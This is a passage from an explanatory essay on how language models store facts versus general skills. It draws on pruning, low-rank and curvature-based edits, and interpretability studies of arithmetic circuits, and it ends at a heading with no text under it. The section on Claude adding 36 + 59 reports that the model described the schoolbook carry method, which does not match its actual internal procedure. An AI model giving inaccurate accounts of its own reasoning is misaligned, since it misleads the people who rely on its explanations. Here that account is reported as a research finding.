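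This rules out a table that needs an exact match, like a computer's dictionary of passwords, but not the looser kind that theorists study, in which a matrix is a sum of outer products. If half of the numbers in the vector for Paris were missing, its overlap with the stored key would fall from 1 to about 0.5, and the output would still point mainly towards France. Such a table can therefore tolerate damage and still have one entry per fact. The models were also tiny, with four layers for addition, and Du and colleagues warn that larger ones may behave differently.

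### Counting weights that have several jobs

The evidence supports a rough location for facts about well-known subjects, mostly in the middle MLP layers as the model processes the end of a name. None of these studies found a set of weights that holds one naturally learned fact and does nothing else. This is a serious problem for counting the weights that hold facts.

A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights can store 1,000 associations of 10 bits each as outer products, with every weight contributing to every association. Adding a general rule to the same matrix, such as a fixed rotation of any input, makes each weight the sum of a part from the associations and a part from the rule. The associations and the rule then each occupy the whole matrix, and nothing in it determines how much of each weight to count toward one or the other. Li's equation needs separate parameter counts for facts and skills,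 so it has no unique solution for this matrix.

The associations' share of the information is still well defined, because they contain 10,000 bits wherever they are stored. If the rule takes 2,000 bits to describe, the associations make up 83% of the information in the matrix. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits of fact their models had learned without knowing where the facts were stored. The bits in a real model's rules are much harder to count, but this is a measurement problem.

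Directions in weight space, however, may be better units than individual weights for finding a boundary. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, the full paper on Goodfire's experiment, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) agree that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably highly distributed, but they could partly separate it from other abilities by direction. Each direction is a pattern across a whole matrix, so even a clean division of directions would not tell us how many weights store facts.

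## What pruning and weight removal take away first

If a model keeps its facts in some weights or directions and its general skills in others, deleting the first group should remove the facts and leave the skills. Most people who prune models only want to make them cheaper to run, but their tests also show which abilities a model loses first. The results conflict. Some methods damage factual recall long before anything else, while others severely damage arithmetic but barely lower scores on knowledge tests.

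### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned four models from the OPT and LLaMA families, with 13 to 33 billion parameters. Their main method, SparseGPT, goes through a model layer by layer and sets weights to zero so that each matrix's output on some sample text changes as little as possible. It looks for the pruned matrix Ŵ that minimises

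‖(W − Ŵ)X‖²

where W is the original matrix and X holds the sample inputs. It then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones.

The researchers tested a model's recall from training separately from its ability to use information in the prompt. In closed-book tests, the model gets only a question. In open-book tests, it also gets a text that contains the answer. In the overriding test, the text gives a made-up answer that contradicts the real one, so recalling the real one doesn't help. In the last test, the model sees 32 lists of four numbers, each labelled according to a hidden rule, and has to label a new list. The table gives the largest share of weights that the researchers could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value.

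| Test | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Closed-book, TriviaQA | 30% |
| Closed-book, WebQuestions | 40% |
| Open-book, TriviaQA | 50% |
| Open-book, NaturalQuestions | 60% |
| Overriding a known fact | 70% |
| Hidden rule: a linear boundary | 60% |
| Hidden rule: a small neural network | 60% |
| Hidden rule: a decision tree | 70% |

Smaller, unpruned models showed the same pattern. Closed-book accuracy was more than 5% lower in the 13-billion-parameter OPT model than in the 30-billion-parameter one, but a 6.7-billion-parameter model still did nearly as well as the largest on open-book questions. Jin and colleagues conjecture that the number of parameters needed for facts grows with the number of independent facts, while a small set of parameters can learn from examples in any prompt. This is very close to the cognitive core that Karpathy described to Patel two years later.

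The thresholds are not fully comparable, because a 5% loss means different things on different tests. Guessing gets almost nothing right on trivia but gets 50% on a choice between two labels, so a model that falls from 80% to 76% on the latter loses 5% of its score but 13% of its advantage over guessing. The overriding test may get easier as a model forgets, since less stored knowledge competes with the prompt. One pruned model improved on it by 9.7%. The gap between thresholds also depends on the pruning method. With Wanda, a simpler method that doesn't adjust the remaining weights, the thresholds were 30% for closed-book TriviaQA, 40% for open-book and 50% for the linear boundary.

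Pruning at 60% also harmed the rest of the model. LLaMA-13B's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, rose from 6.6 to 10.0.

Jin and colleagues also pruned the MLP and attention layers of LLaMA-13B separately. Removing 60% of the MLP weights reduced accuracy on closed-book trivia by 14% more than removing 60% of the attention weights, while both reduced the model's ability to learn a linear boundary by similar amounts. This fits the view that MLP layers are the main store of facts. But LLaMA-13B has about twice as many weights in its MLP layers as in its attention layers, so the MLP test also removed about twice as many.

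### Removing whole layers

Deleting entire layers gives nearly the opposite result. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for blocks of consecutive layers that hardly change the residual stream. They compared the stream x before a block with the stream y after it, using the angle between them:

d = (1/π) arccos(x · y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖))

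The distance d is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are perpendicular. They removed the block with the smallest d, usually among the deeper layers, joined the remaining parts and repaired the join with a little fine-tuning.

When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama 2 models, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, held steady until about half of the layers were gone, then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came at 35% of layers removed for Mistral 7B and 20% for the Qwen models. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, began to fall with the first layers removed. Gromov and colleagues conclude that the shallow layers probably matter most for storing knowledge, and the deeper ones for computations such as mathematical reasoning.

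Newer models are even more fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), Wang, Lyu and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-8B, which can write out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, collapsed when they removed one layer and was near zero when they had removed a tenth of them, while its MMLU score declined only gradually. Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions did not restore its ability to benefit from longer reasoning. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), removing middle or deep layers also sharply reduced GSM8K scores.

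Pruned models can fail at arithmetic even when they don't have to write coherent text. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 200 small sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B caused large drops in accuracy. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing layer 23 caused a surge of unbalanced parentheses in code. Matching parentheses is a clear example of an algorithm, since a program can do it for any text by keeping a count or a short stack. Whatever mechanism these models use for it, pruning damaged it early.

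Shrestha and colleagues then removed a quarter of the layers from three models and retrained all the remaining weights on the original models' own solutions to school maths problems. Pruning had cut Llama's score on GSM8K from 79.3% to 0.9%, and retraining raised it to 51.5%. Qwen fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral scored 46.1% before pruning and only 11.3% after retraining. After a more general kind of retraining, Llama regained about 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out a solution.

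### Why the order of loss reverses

Part of the conflict comes from scoring. In a closed-book trivia test, a model has to produce the answer, while on MMLU it only has to choose one of four, and a much fainter trace of the fact may be enough for that. MMLU scores can therefore hold up under damage that would ruin open recall, which Gromov's team did not test.

*You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested mixture-of-experts models by running fewer experts on each token, without deleting any. Qwen3-30B-A3B normally runs eight of its 128 experts. With six, it kept 97.5% of its score on knowledge questions, slightly less than it kept on mathematics, code and general reasoning. With two, it kept far more of its score on knowledge (60.4%) than on mathematics and code (13.5%). The 60.4% overstates how much knowledge the model retained, because all four knowledge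 tests are multiple choice. Guessing would average about 31% on them, so a model that started at 70% would keep about 45% of its score even if it had lost everything it knew.

Pruning damage also matters more in longer derivations, because errors accumulate. A model that slips on 1% of its steps will get 99% of one-step questions right but complete only 37% of hundred-step derivations without a slip. *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) describes a pruned model that lost 1.9 points on GSM8K and 14.0 on the much harder AIME problems. Its reasoning on GSM8K also doubled in length, from 386 to 799 tokens. Gromov's team tested a version of MMLU in which the model reasons in writing first, and accuracy held up under layer removal about as well as on the ordinary version. But Llama 2 70B scored only about 43% on it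 before any pruning, against 69% without the written reasoning, so the reasoning can't have been contributing much.

Some apparent losses of reasoning after pruning are failures to stop generating text. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned scattered weights from several reasoning models and looked at how they did on maths problems that the unpruned models had solved. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

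| Weights removed | Correct | Never finished | Finished with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |

Nearly all of the extra failures at 60% were attempts that never produced a final answer. In 41% of these unfinished attempts, the model had already reached the right answer, typically 13% of the way through, then kept rechecking it in a loop until it ran out of tokens. Allowing four times as many tokens hardly helped, but adding a single fixed vector to the residual stream to push the model towards finishing improved accuracy. So these models had kept more of their reasoning ability than their scores suggested. Failure to finish does not explain the errors on Shrestha's sums, which needed only one token to answer.

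Whether a model loses facts or skills first probably depends mostly on what researchers remove. Removing individual weights throughout the model tends to damage open recall first, while removing whole layers tends to damage multi-step computation first. SparseGPT removes weights from every matrix while trying to keep each layer's output the same, so a procedure that runs through many layers keeps all its stages, though each becomes a little less exact. Removing a layer takes out a whole stage. A calculation that needs the deep layers in sequence cannot survive their loss, but a fact that the middle layers have already retrieved can.

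### Deletions that bring facts back

A third way to shrink a matrix is to remove directions from it. Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of outer products,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the sizes σ in descending order. Dropping the terms with small σ gives a low-rank approximation, which is the closest possible matrix with that number of terms. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, did this to one matrix at a time in already trained models, a method they call LASER.

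Truncating matrices in early MLP layers harmed the model, but truncating them in late MLP layers often improved it. The best single truncation raised GPT-J's accuracy on a set of Wikipedia facts from 13.1% to 24.0% without further training. The gains were largest for facts that appeared rarely in the training data.

GPT-J had often answered these questions with a word such as "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only the small terms of the matrix, it gave either common words like these or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the large and small terms pushed the model towards different answers, and that adding them together favoured a bland word that neither set strongly supported.

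The edit was the most helpful one found in a search over many layers and amounts of truncation, so the result doesn't mean that a typical truncation improves recall. GPT-J's score on another set of questions, HotPotQA, didn't improve. But the gain on Wikipedia facts held for questions outside the search, so the weights must have contained those facts beforehand, even though the model couldn't produce them. A wrong answer after a deletion is therefore weak evidence that the fact is gone, because something else may be stopping the model from producing it.

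### Loss curvature

Goodfire wanted to remove memorised text without having to list it, and so needed a way to recognise the directions that support it. It used the curvature of the loss. Training moves a model's weights θ towards a point where the average loss L is low and nearly level. From such a point, a small step of size δ in direction v changes the loss by about

L(θ + δv) − L(θ) ≈ ½ δ² vᵀHv

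H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to every pair of weights. The loss's curvature in direction v is vᵀHv. If it is large, even a small step in that direction makes the model noticeably worse.

Earlier research had found high curvature around memorised examples, while Goodfire looks for memorisation where curvature is low. These are consistent because the earlier work measured the loss on one example and Goodfire averages it over many. Suppose a model has 1,000 training texts. One direction supports a skill used in all of them, and each text's loss has a curvature of 1 along it. Another direction supports a single memorised text, whose loss has a curvature of 100 along it, and the other 999 texts don't depend on it. For the memorised text, the curvature is 100 times as high along the second direction as along the first. Averaged over all the texts, the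 second direction's curvature is only 100/1,000 = 0.1, a tenth of the first's. A direction with low average curvature is therefore one that few inputs depend on, though those few may depend on it heavily.

Nobody can compute the Hessian of a large model directly. One MLP matrix in OLMo-2 7B, the open model that Goodfire edited, has about 45 million weights, so its Hessian would have about 2 × 10^15 entries. Goodfire used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which replaces this table with two much smaller ones:

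F ≈ G ⊗ A, where A = E[aaᵀ] and G = E[ggᵀ]

F is the matrix's share of the average curvature. The vector a is the matrix's input at a given token, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. E is the average over many tokens, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one table by every entry of the other. A records which input patterns are common, and G records which changes to the output affect the loss. A and G together have about 140 million entries. The gradients come from answers sampled from the model's own predictions, so the method needs ordinary text but no labels.

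Each table has its own set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, and each eigenvector has a size. Pairing an output direction uᵢ of size λᵢ with an input direction vⱼ of size μⱼ gives a direction in weight space, the outer product uᵢvⱼᵀ, with a curvature of about λᵢμⱼ. The whole weight matrix is a weighted sum of these pairs:

W = Σᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, with cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

To edit the matrix, Goodfire ranked the pairs by curvature, kept the top pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set cᵢⱼ to zero for the rest. It edited two of the three matrices in MLP layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model. It chose the layers and threshold through a search that used some passages the model was known to have memorised.

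The edit reduced the share of memorised training passages that the model could reproduce exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. For historical quotations, which were not used in the search, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Goodfire compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, a method that uses a list of unwanted texts to learn which weights to delete. BalancedSubnet did almost as well on passages like those on its list, with 6.0% still reproduced exactly, but 60% of the quotations remained. Low curvature therefore seems to be a common property of memorised texts, including texts that were not used to develop the method.

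Truncating by singular values, much as LASER does, also works, and left 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. The edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

Goodfire also tried the method on an image classifier trained with random labels on 10% of the pictures. After the edit, the model reproduced 3.5% of those wrong labels, down from 81.6%. In two thirds of cases, it now gave the picture's true label, even though it had never been trained on that label for that picture. Du and colleagues had found a similar result in their small addition models.

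### From recitation to logic

The edited language model then took a wide range of tests. The table gives the share of its original score that it kept.

| Kind of task | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in the prompt (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions without it (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The gap between open-book and closed-book questions matches the one Jin's team found with a quite different method. On TriviaQA, the score fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model had no supporting article, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when it had one. Together, the two experiments are better evidence than either alone that recall from the weights is more fragile than reading from the prompt, at least when researchers delete scattered weights or directions and keep every layer.

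Among factual questions, accuracy fell most on those about rare relations. It changed by a few points at most for a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but fell by 78% for companies' chief executives. The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. These losses don't necessarily contradict LASER's gains on rare facts, because those gains were on questions the model had been getting wrong, and a direction that drowns out one weakly stored fact may also hold another.

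The edit reduced performance in mathematics more than in factual recall, and the errors were mostly in the arithmetic. In one GSM8K problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both before and after the edit, the model correctly calculated 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, then set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260, but the edited one answered 220. On MMLU-Pro, a harder general test, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score hardly changed.

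The individual results are less consistent than the groups in the table. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 reasoning tests, the edit raised the model's score for evaluating expressions such as "not True and False" from 76.4% to 81.2%. But it lowered the score for counting the objects in a list from 62.4% to 39.6%, and for arithmetic with several steps from 29.2% to 11.6%, which is 40% of the original. Counting is a simple general procedure, so if the edit removed only lookup tables, the counting score should not have fallen unless the model uses tables to count.

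Goodfire also found support for the spectrum without deleting anything, by measuring how strongly different inputs act on the high-curvature and low-curvature directions of the three layers. Memorised passages acted on the low-curvature directions about 1.6 times as strongly as questions that came with a relevant fact. Simple sums and closed-book trivia resembled the memorised passages, and logic problems resembled ordinary text. Sums make more use of the low-curvature directions, so the damage to arithmetic isn't just a side effect of imprecise deletion.

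### Shares of curvature, directions and parameters

We would confuse three different quantities if we read the 60% in Goodfire's edit as the share of the model that is general machinery and the other 40% as memory.

The 60% is a share of curvature, and the share of directions kept can be far smaller, because a few directions may have most of the curvature. Suppose ten of a matrix's 1,000 directions have a curvature of 60 each and the other 990 have a total curvature of 400. Keeping the top ten preserves 60% of the curvature and 1% of the directions. If all 1,000 had the same curvature, keeping 60% of it would take 600 directions.

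Zeroing some directions in a matrix changes nearly every weight but doesn't reduce the number of non-zero weights, so the share of directions removed is not a share of parameters removed. Goodfire edited six matrices, which contain about 270 million weights, a little under 4% of the model. That is the share of weights it altered, not the share it removed or the share that stored memorised text. Goodfire reports its setting for the language model as a share of curvature and doesn't give the corresponding share of directions or parameters.

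Even a count of directions wouldn't show how many facts the model stores. Goodfire chose the 60% threshold because it suppressed recitation without too much other damage, and there is no mathematical boundary at that point. The range of scores also depends on the threshold. A milder one would presumably have preserved more than 86% of closed-book recall, and a harsher one might have started to damage logic.

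### Rarely used algorithms

Researchers can delete a large part of a model and harm little except its memory. This would strongly support Karpathy's picture if it showed that the deleted part was memory, but weights can be removed with little loss for several reasons. They may hold facts that no test covers. They may duplicate other weights, in which case either copy can go but not both. They may hold nothing, since a model need not fill its capacity. Any mixture of these would explain why Jin's team could remove 60% of the weights with little loss on open-book questions.

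The low-curvature directions that the edit removes may also hold an algorithm that the model rarely uses. For example, the last digit of an older, ten-digit ISBN is a check digit, which a short calculation can produce from the other nine. Suppose a model has learned this calculation and uses it on one token in ten million, and that it uses a particular person's birthday equally often. If the direction for each has a curvature of 100 on the tokens that need it and zero on the rest, both have an average curvature of 0.00001. K-FAC would rank them equally, so the edit would remove an algorithm that works for any ten-digit ISBN along with the birthday, which is a single table entry.

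Some associations are so common in training that they will also look like general machinery, which may be why recall of countries' largest cities survived Goodfire's edit. Curvature measures how many inputs depend on a direction and how strongly, but not whether the mechanism has a short description or works on unseen cases. Goodfire's researchers partly accept this, writing that the directions they removed could hold "precise and sophisticated structure" as well as memorised material.

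An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying rarity and generality independently. Most of the setup already exists in Huang and colleagues' modular addition task, which holds back half of its questions from training. A researcher could add a second task in the same format but with random answers, which a model can only memorise, and train a model on rare and common versions of both. Correct answers to the held-back sums would confirm that the model had learned a procedure for addition. The researcher would then apply the curvature edit and test which of the four tasks the model could still do.

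| Inserted task | If the edit removes whatever is rarely used | If the edit removes tables |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, common | Kept | Kept |
| Addition, rare | Lost | Kept |
| Random answers, common | Kept | Lost |
| Random answers, rare | Lost | Lost |

A fair comparison would have the model use the addition procedure as many times in all as it uses each entry in the table of random answers, for example 10,000 times. The model uses the procedure for every sum, but it uses a table entry only when that entry's question comes up. If both tasks had 5,000 questions and appeared equally often, the model would use the procedure 5,000 times as often as any one entry, and the table would look rarer even though the tasks were matched.

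How performance fails as the researcher lowers the threshold step by step would give a further clue. A table with separate entries should lose some answers while others remain perfect, whereas a single procedure should get worse on trained and held-back questions together. Without a test like this, the damage to OLMo's arithmetic could mean either that the model was looking up small sums in something like a table, or that it was running an exact procedure that K-FAC didn't rank highly because too few of the model's inputs needed it.

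## Whether arithmetic and reasoning run on general algorithms

Karpathy expects that removing a language model's facts would leave a compact set of algorithms. It could instead leave thousands of narrow rules, each covering some of the cases, which would take far longer to describe. Addition is the best test of which is right, because it has a known short procedure and researchers can check every answer.

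### Adding on a circle

The best-understood algorithm inside a trained transformer does modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The model had 512 MLP neurons and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

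Nanda and colleagues worked out its procedure from the weights. It places each number on several circles and adds by rotation.

1. The embedding turns a number a into cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), its position on circle k. Here wₖ = 2πk/113, so adding 1 to a moves it k/113 of a turn.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the positions of a and b through the identities
cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
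sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), where αₖ is the weight of circle k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On the circle with k = 14, the number 100 is at 0.389 of a turn and 50 is at 0.195. These add up to 0.584 of a turn, which is the position of 37, the right answer. But 29 is only 1/113 of a turn further on, so the cosine of the angle between 29 and 37 is 0.998, and this circle barely separates them. The two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle with k = 35, where the cosine is −0.99. The model uses five circles, and only the right answer has a cosine of 1 on all of them.

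The model did no better than chance when the researchers removed these five frequencies, but it improved slightly when they removed the other 95%. The formula in step 3 accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's scores. The procedure fits in a few lines and works on pairs the model never saw, so it passes both tests for an algorithm.

The model first memorised its training pairs and failed on the rest, then abruptly generalised after about 10,000 passes through the data, a pattern known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the circles had been forming gradually the whole time, so for a while the weights held both a lookup table and an algorithm for the same task. Performance on the unseen pairs jumped when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers.

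Other small networks solve such problems differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a different circuit for the same additions. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found networks using every frequency at once, which looked even messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simple pattern by measuring the frequencies differently. The network treats each number as a power of one base number, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When frequencies are measured over the exponents, the embedding uses only a few of them and the neurons fall into clean groups. A mechanism that looks like many unrelated parts may therefore have a short description that nobody has found yet.

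### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found no general algorithm behind the arithmetic that large language models learn from ordinary text. They studied four models on problems such as 226 − 68, using numbers that each model reads as a single token. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output from a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position. In Llama 3 8B, a simple classifier could read the right answer at that position from layer 16 onwards.

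They then repeated the test on single neurons. About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, or 1.5% of each layer, were enough for correct answers. That is about 3,200 neurons for each of the four basic operations. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for one operation mattered only for that operation.

Nikankin and colleagues listed simple patterns, such as "the first number is even", and wrote a program to compare them with the problems that activated each neuron. The program matched 91% of the neurons to at least one pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

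No such rule gives the answer by itself, but several together can. For example, the answer to 226 − 68 is 158, which is in the range from 150 to 180. A rule for answers ending in 8 would narrow this range to 158, 168 and 178, and a tighter range would leave only 158. Combining rules saves a lot of space, because ten rules for ranges and ten for last digits can pick out any number from 0 to 99, whereas a full table of two-digit sums needs 10,000 entries.

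Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, the rules gave the right answer less support in total.

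Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation. They acknowledge that they chose the patterns themselves, and that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. The multiplication result is another reason for caution, because sorting neurons by a hand-made list of patterns can't rule out a shorter description of the whole mechanism.

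### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed one. They studied three models, two of which Nikankin's team had also used, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In the residual stream, the vector for a number a is close to

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

where C is a fixed matrix. The first entry records the number's size, and each cosine and sine together give its position on a circle that repeats every T numbers. A point that moves steadily along a line while going round a circle traces a helix. For 36 + 59, the circles hold these remainders:

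| | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 59 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 59 |
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 5 | 95 |

Each column is a small problem in modular addition, like the one Nanda and colleagues studied.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then restored only the part of the original number's vector that the helix formula captures. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for restoring the whole vector and 6.1 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. With only 1% of its neurons working normally, the model could still complete 80% of the problems.

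The evidence is weakest for the middle step. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the same trigonometric identities as the small transformer, but they could not isolate that calculation. They also suggest that a model may run this method alongside several others. The helix explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other models', and it did worse than the statistical summary on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right, which is poor for an exact algorithm.

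### The path of 36 + 59 through Claude

In an article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. Using a method from a companion article, they trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers with features that people can mostly interpret, then measured how strongly each feature drives later ones. They found several paths running in parallel. The table shows the least precise path and the one for the last digit.

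| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Read the second number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Look up the pair | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ending in 6 plus ending in 9 |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ending in 5 |

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't have to carry a 1, as long as its estimate of the sum is off by less than 5.

The researchers tested these paths by reversing the sign of some features. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the model's answer to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9, and left the size estimate mostly intact. By the same logic, reversing those for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The paths predict most effects of such changes, but they don't completely describe how the model adds.

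The last-digit path contains a lookup table of memorised sums of one-digit numbers. The companion article explains why the model needs one. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. If a feature for "the sum is 5" read both numbers directly, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both have to be positive. Those two totals add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the total for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 would also be positive, and the feature would be active on a wrong sum. The model therefore needs an intermediate step with features for particular pairs of digits.

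The model uses these table entries in a surprisingly wide range of contexts. The feature for "6 plus 9" is also active on a table of astronomical observations, where a period of 38 or 39 minutes that began at minute 6 should end at minute 45. It is also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. This is the sum 36 + 59 again, though the text never mentions addition. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

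School addition has the same structure, with a table of 100 digit sums and a short procedure for lining up columns and carrying. Claude uses a different procedure, but when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method, saying it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It presumably learned that explanation from people's descriptions of arithmetic, separately from learning to add.

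### One adder for numbers and months

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (May 2026) describes an adder that Llama 3.1 8B uses for more than sums. To find the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the full evidence.

Researchers copied part of the residual stream around layer 18 from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months. The model then answered "February", the month 14 corresponds to, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month. Even when the model named the wrong month for "twenty months after October", the copied vector often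 showed that it had correctly added 20 and 10 to get 30.

In layer 18's MLP, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the total, do most of the layer's adding. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero lowered it only to 86%. Nearly all the neurons for months, weekdays and hours are among these 28. The 28 form separate groups for circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle of 100 could in principle identify any two-digit sum, but neighbouring numbers are very close together on it. Two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even help separate them, and without those two the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer.

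Each of Llama's MLP neurons multiplies two values computed from its input. On questions about months, days or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value from each number, which gives the kind of product the trigonometric identities require. These neurons are also not subject to the constraint that forces Anthropic's features to go through a table of pairs, so a model with this design might not need such a table.

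Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to change the model's answers. They did not examine how 14 becomes February. That step could be a small table in which 2, 14 and 26 all lead to the same month. Llama could not find remainders after division by 12 when asked directly, which makes a general procedure for remainders less likely.

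### Rules, waves and tables

Much of the disagreement between these accounts is about the level of description. If a neuron's input rises and falls with a period of 10 as the sum increases, and the neuron is active only near the peak, it will respond to sums ending in, say, 4, 5 or 6. Nikankin and colleagues would classify this neuron as a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark as a reading from the circle of 10. The neuron Du and colleagues found in their addition model also fits both descriptions, because it responds to two ranges of sums that are 5,000 apart. Anthropic's researchers call the helix account complementary to their own.

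The accounts do conflict over how much a short formula leaves out. Anthropic's companion article reports important features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95, which don't fit a description in terms of waves. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations of GPT-J's main neurons with values from their formulas, the model kept only about 75% of its performance. If the lost performance is due to noise, the model runs an algorithm imprecisely. If it is due to special cases the model has learned, a full description has to list them, as it does for irregular plurals.

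Testing the models on unseen sums would not settle this, because their training data may have included every pair of two-digit numbers. The reuse of addition circuits for months and publication dates is better evidence, because a list of answers to sums would not help there. The circuits are therefore general across subjects, but they look much narrower across numbers and operations. All four studies used small numbers, and many of the neurons that matter for addition don't matter for subtraction. None of the circuits is a procedure for numbers of any length, like those in the tiny transformers that add ten-digit numbers.

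The neuron counts give some idea of the share of weights involved. The percentages below follow from the size of each neuron's weight vectors.

| Study | Model | Neurons | Weights in those neurons | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 3,200 per operation | 39 million | 0.5% |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | 4,587 | 38 million | 0.6% |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 | 344,000 | 0.004% |

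The last figure is so small partly because it covers only one step in one layer, with the rest of the model intact. All three figures leave out the attention heads and embeddings that the adders need, and the same neurons may also serve other functions. Even so, small sums seem to take up a tiny part of a model. A mechanism that stores digit sums might also explain why Goodfire's curvature edit damaged arithmetic so badly, though that edit was made to a different model, OLMo.

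### The training text behind an answer

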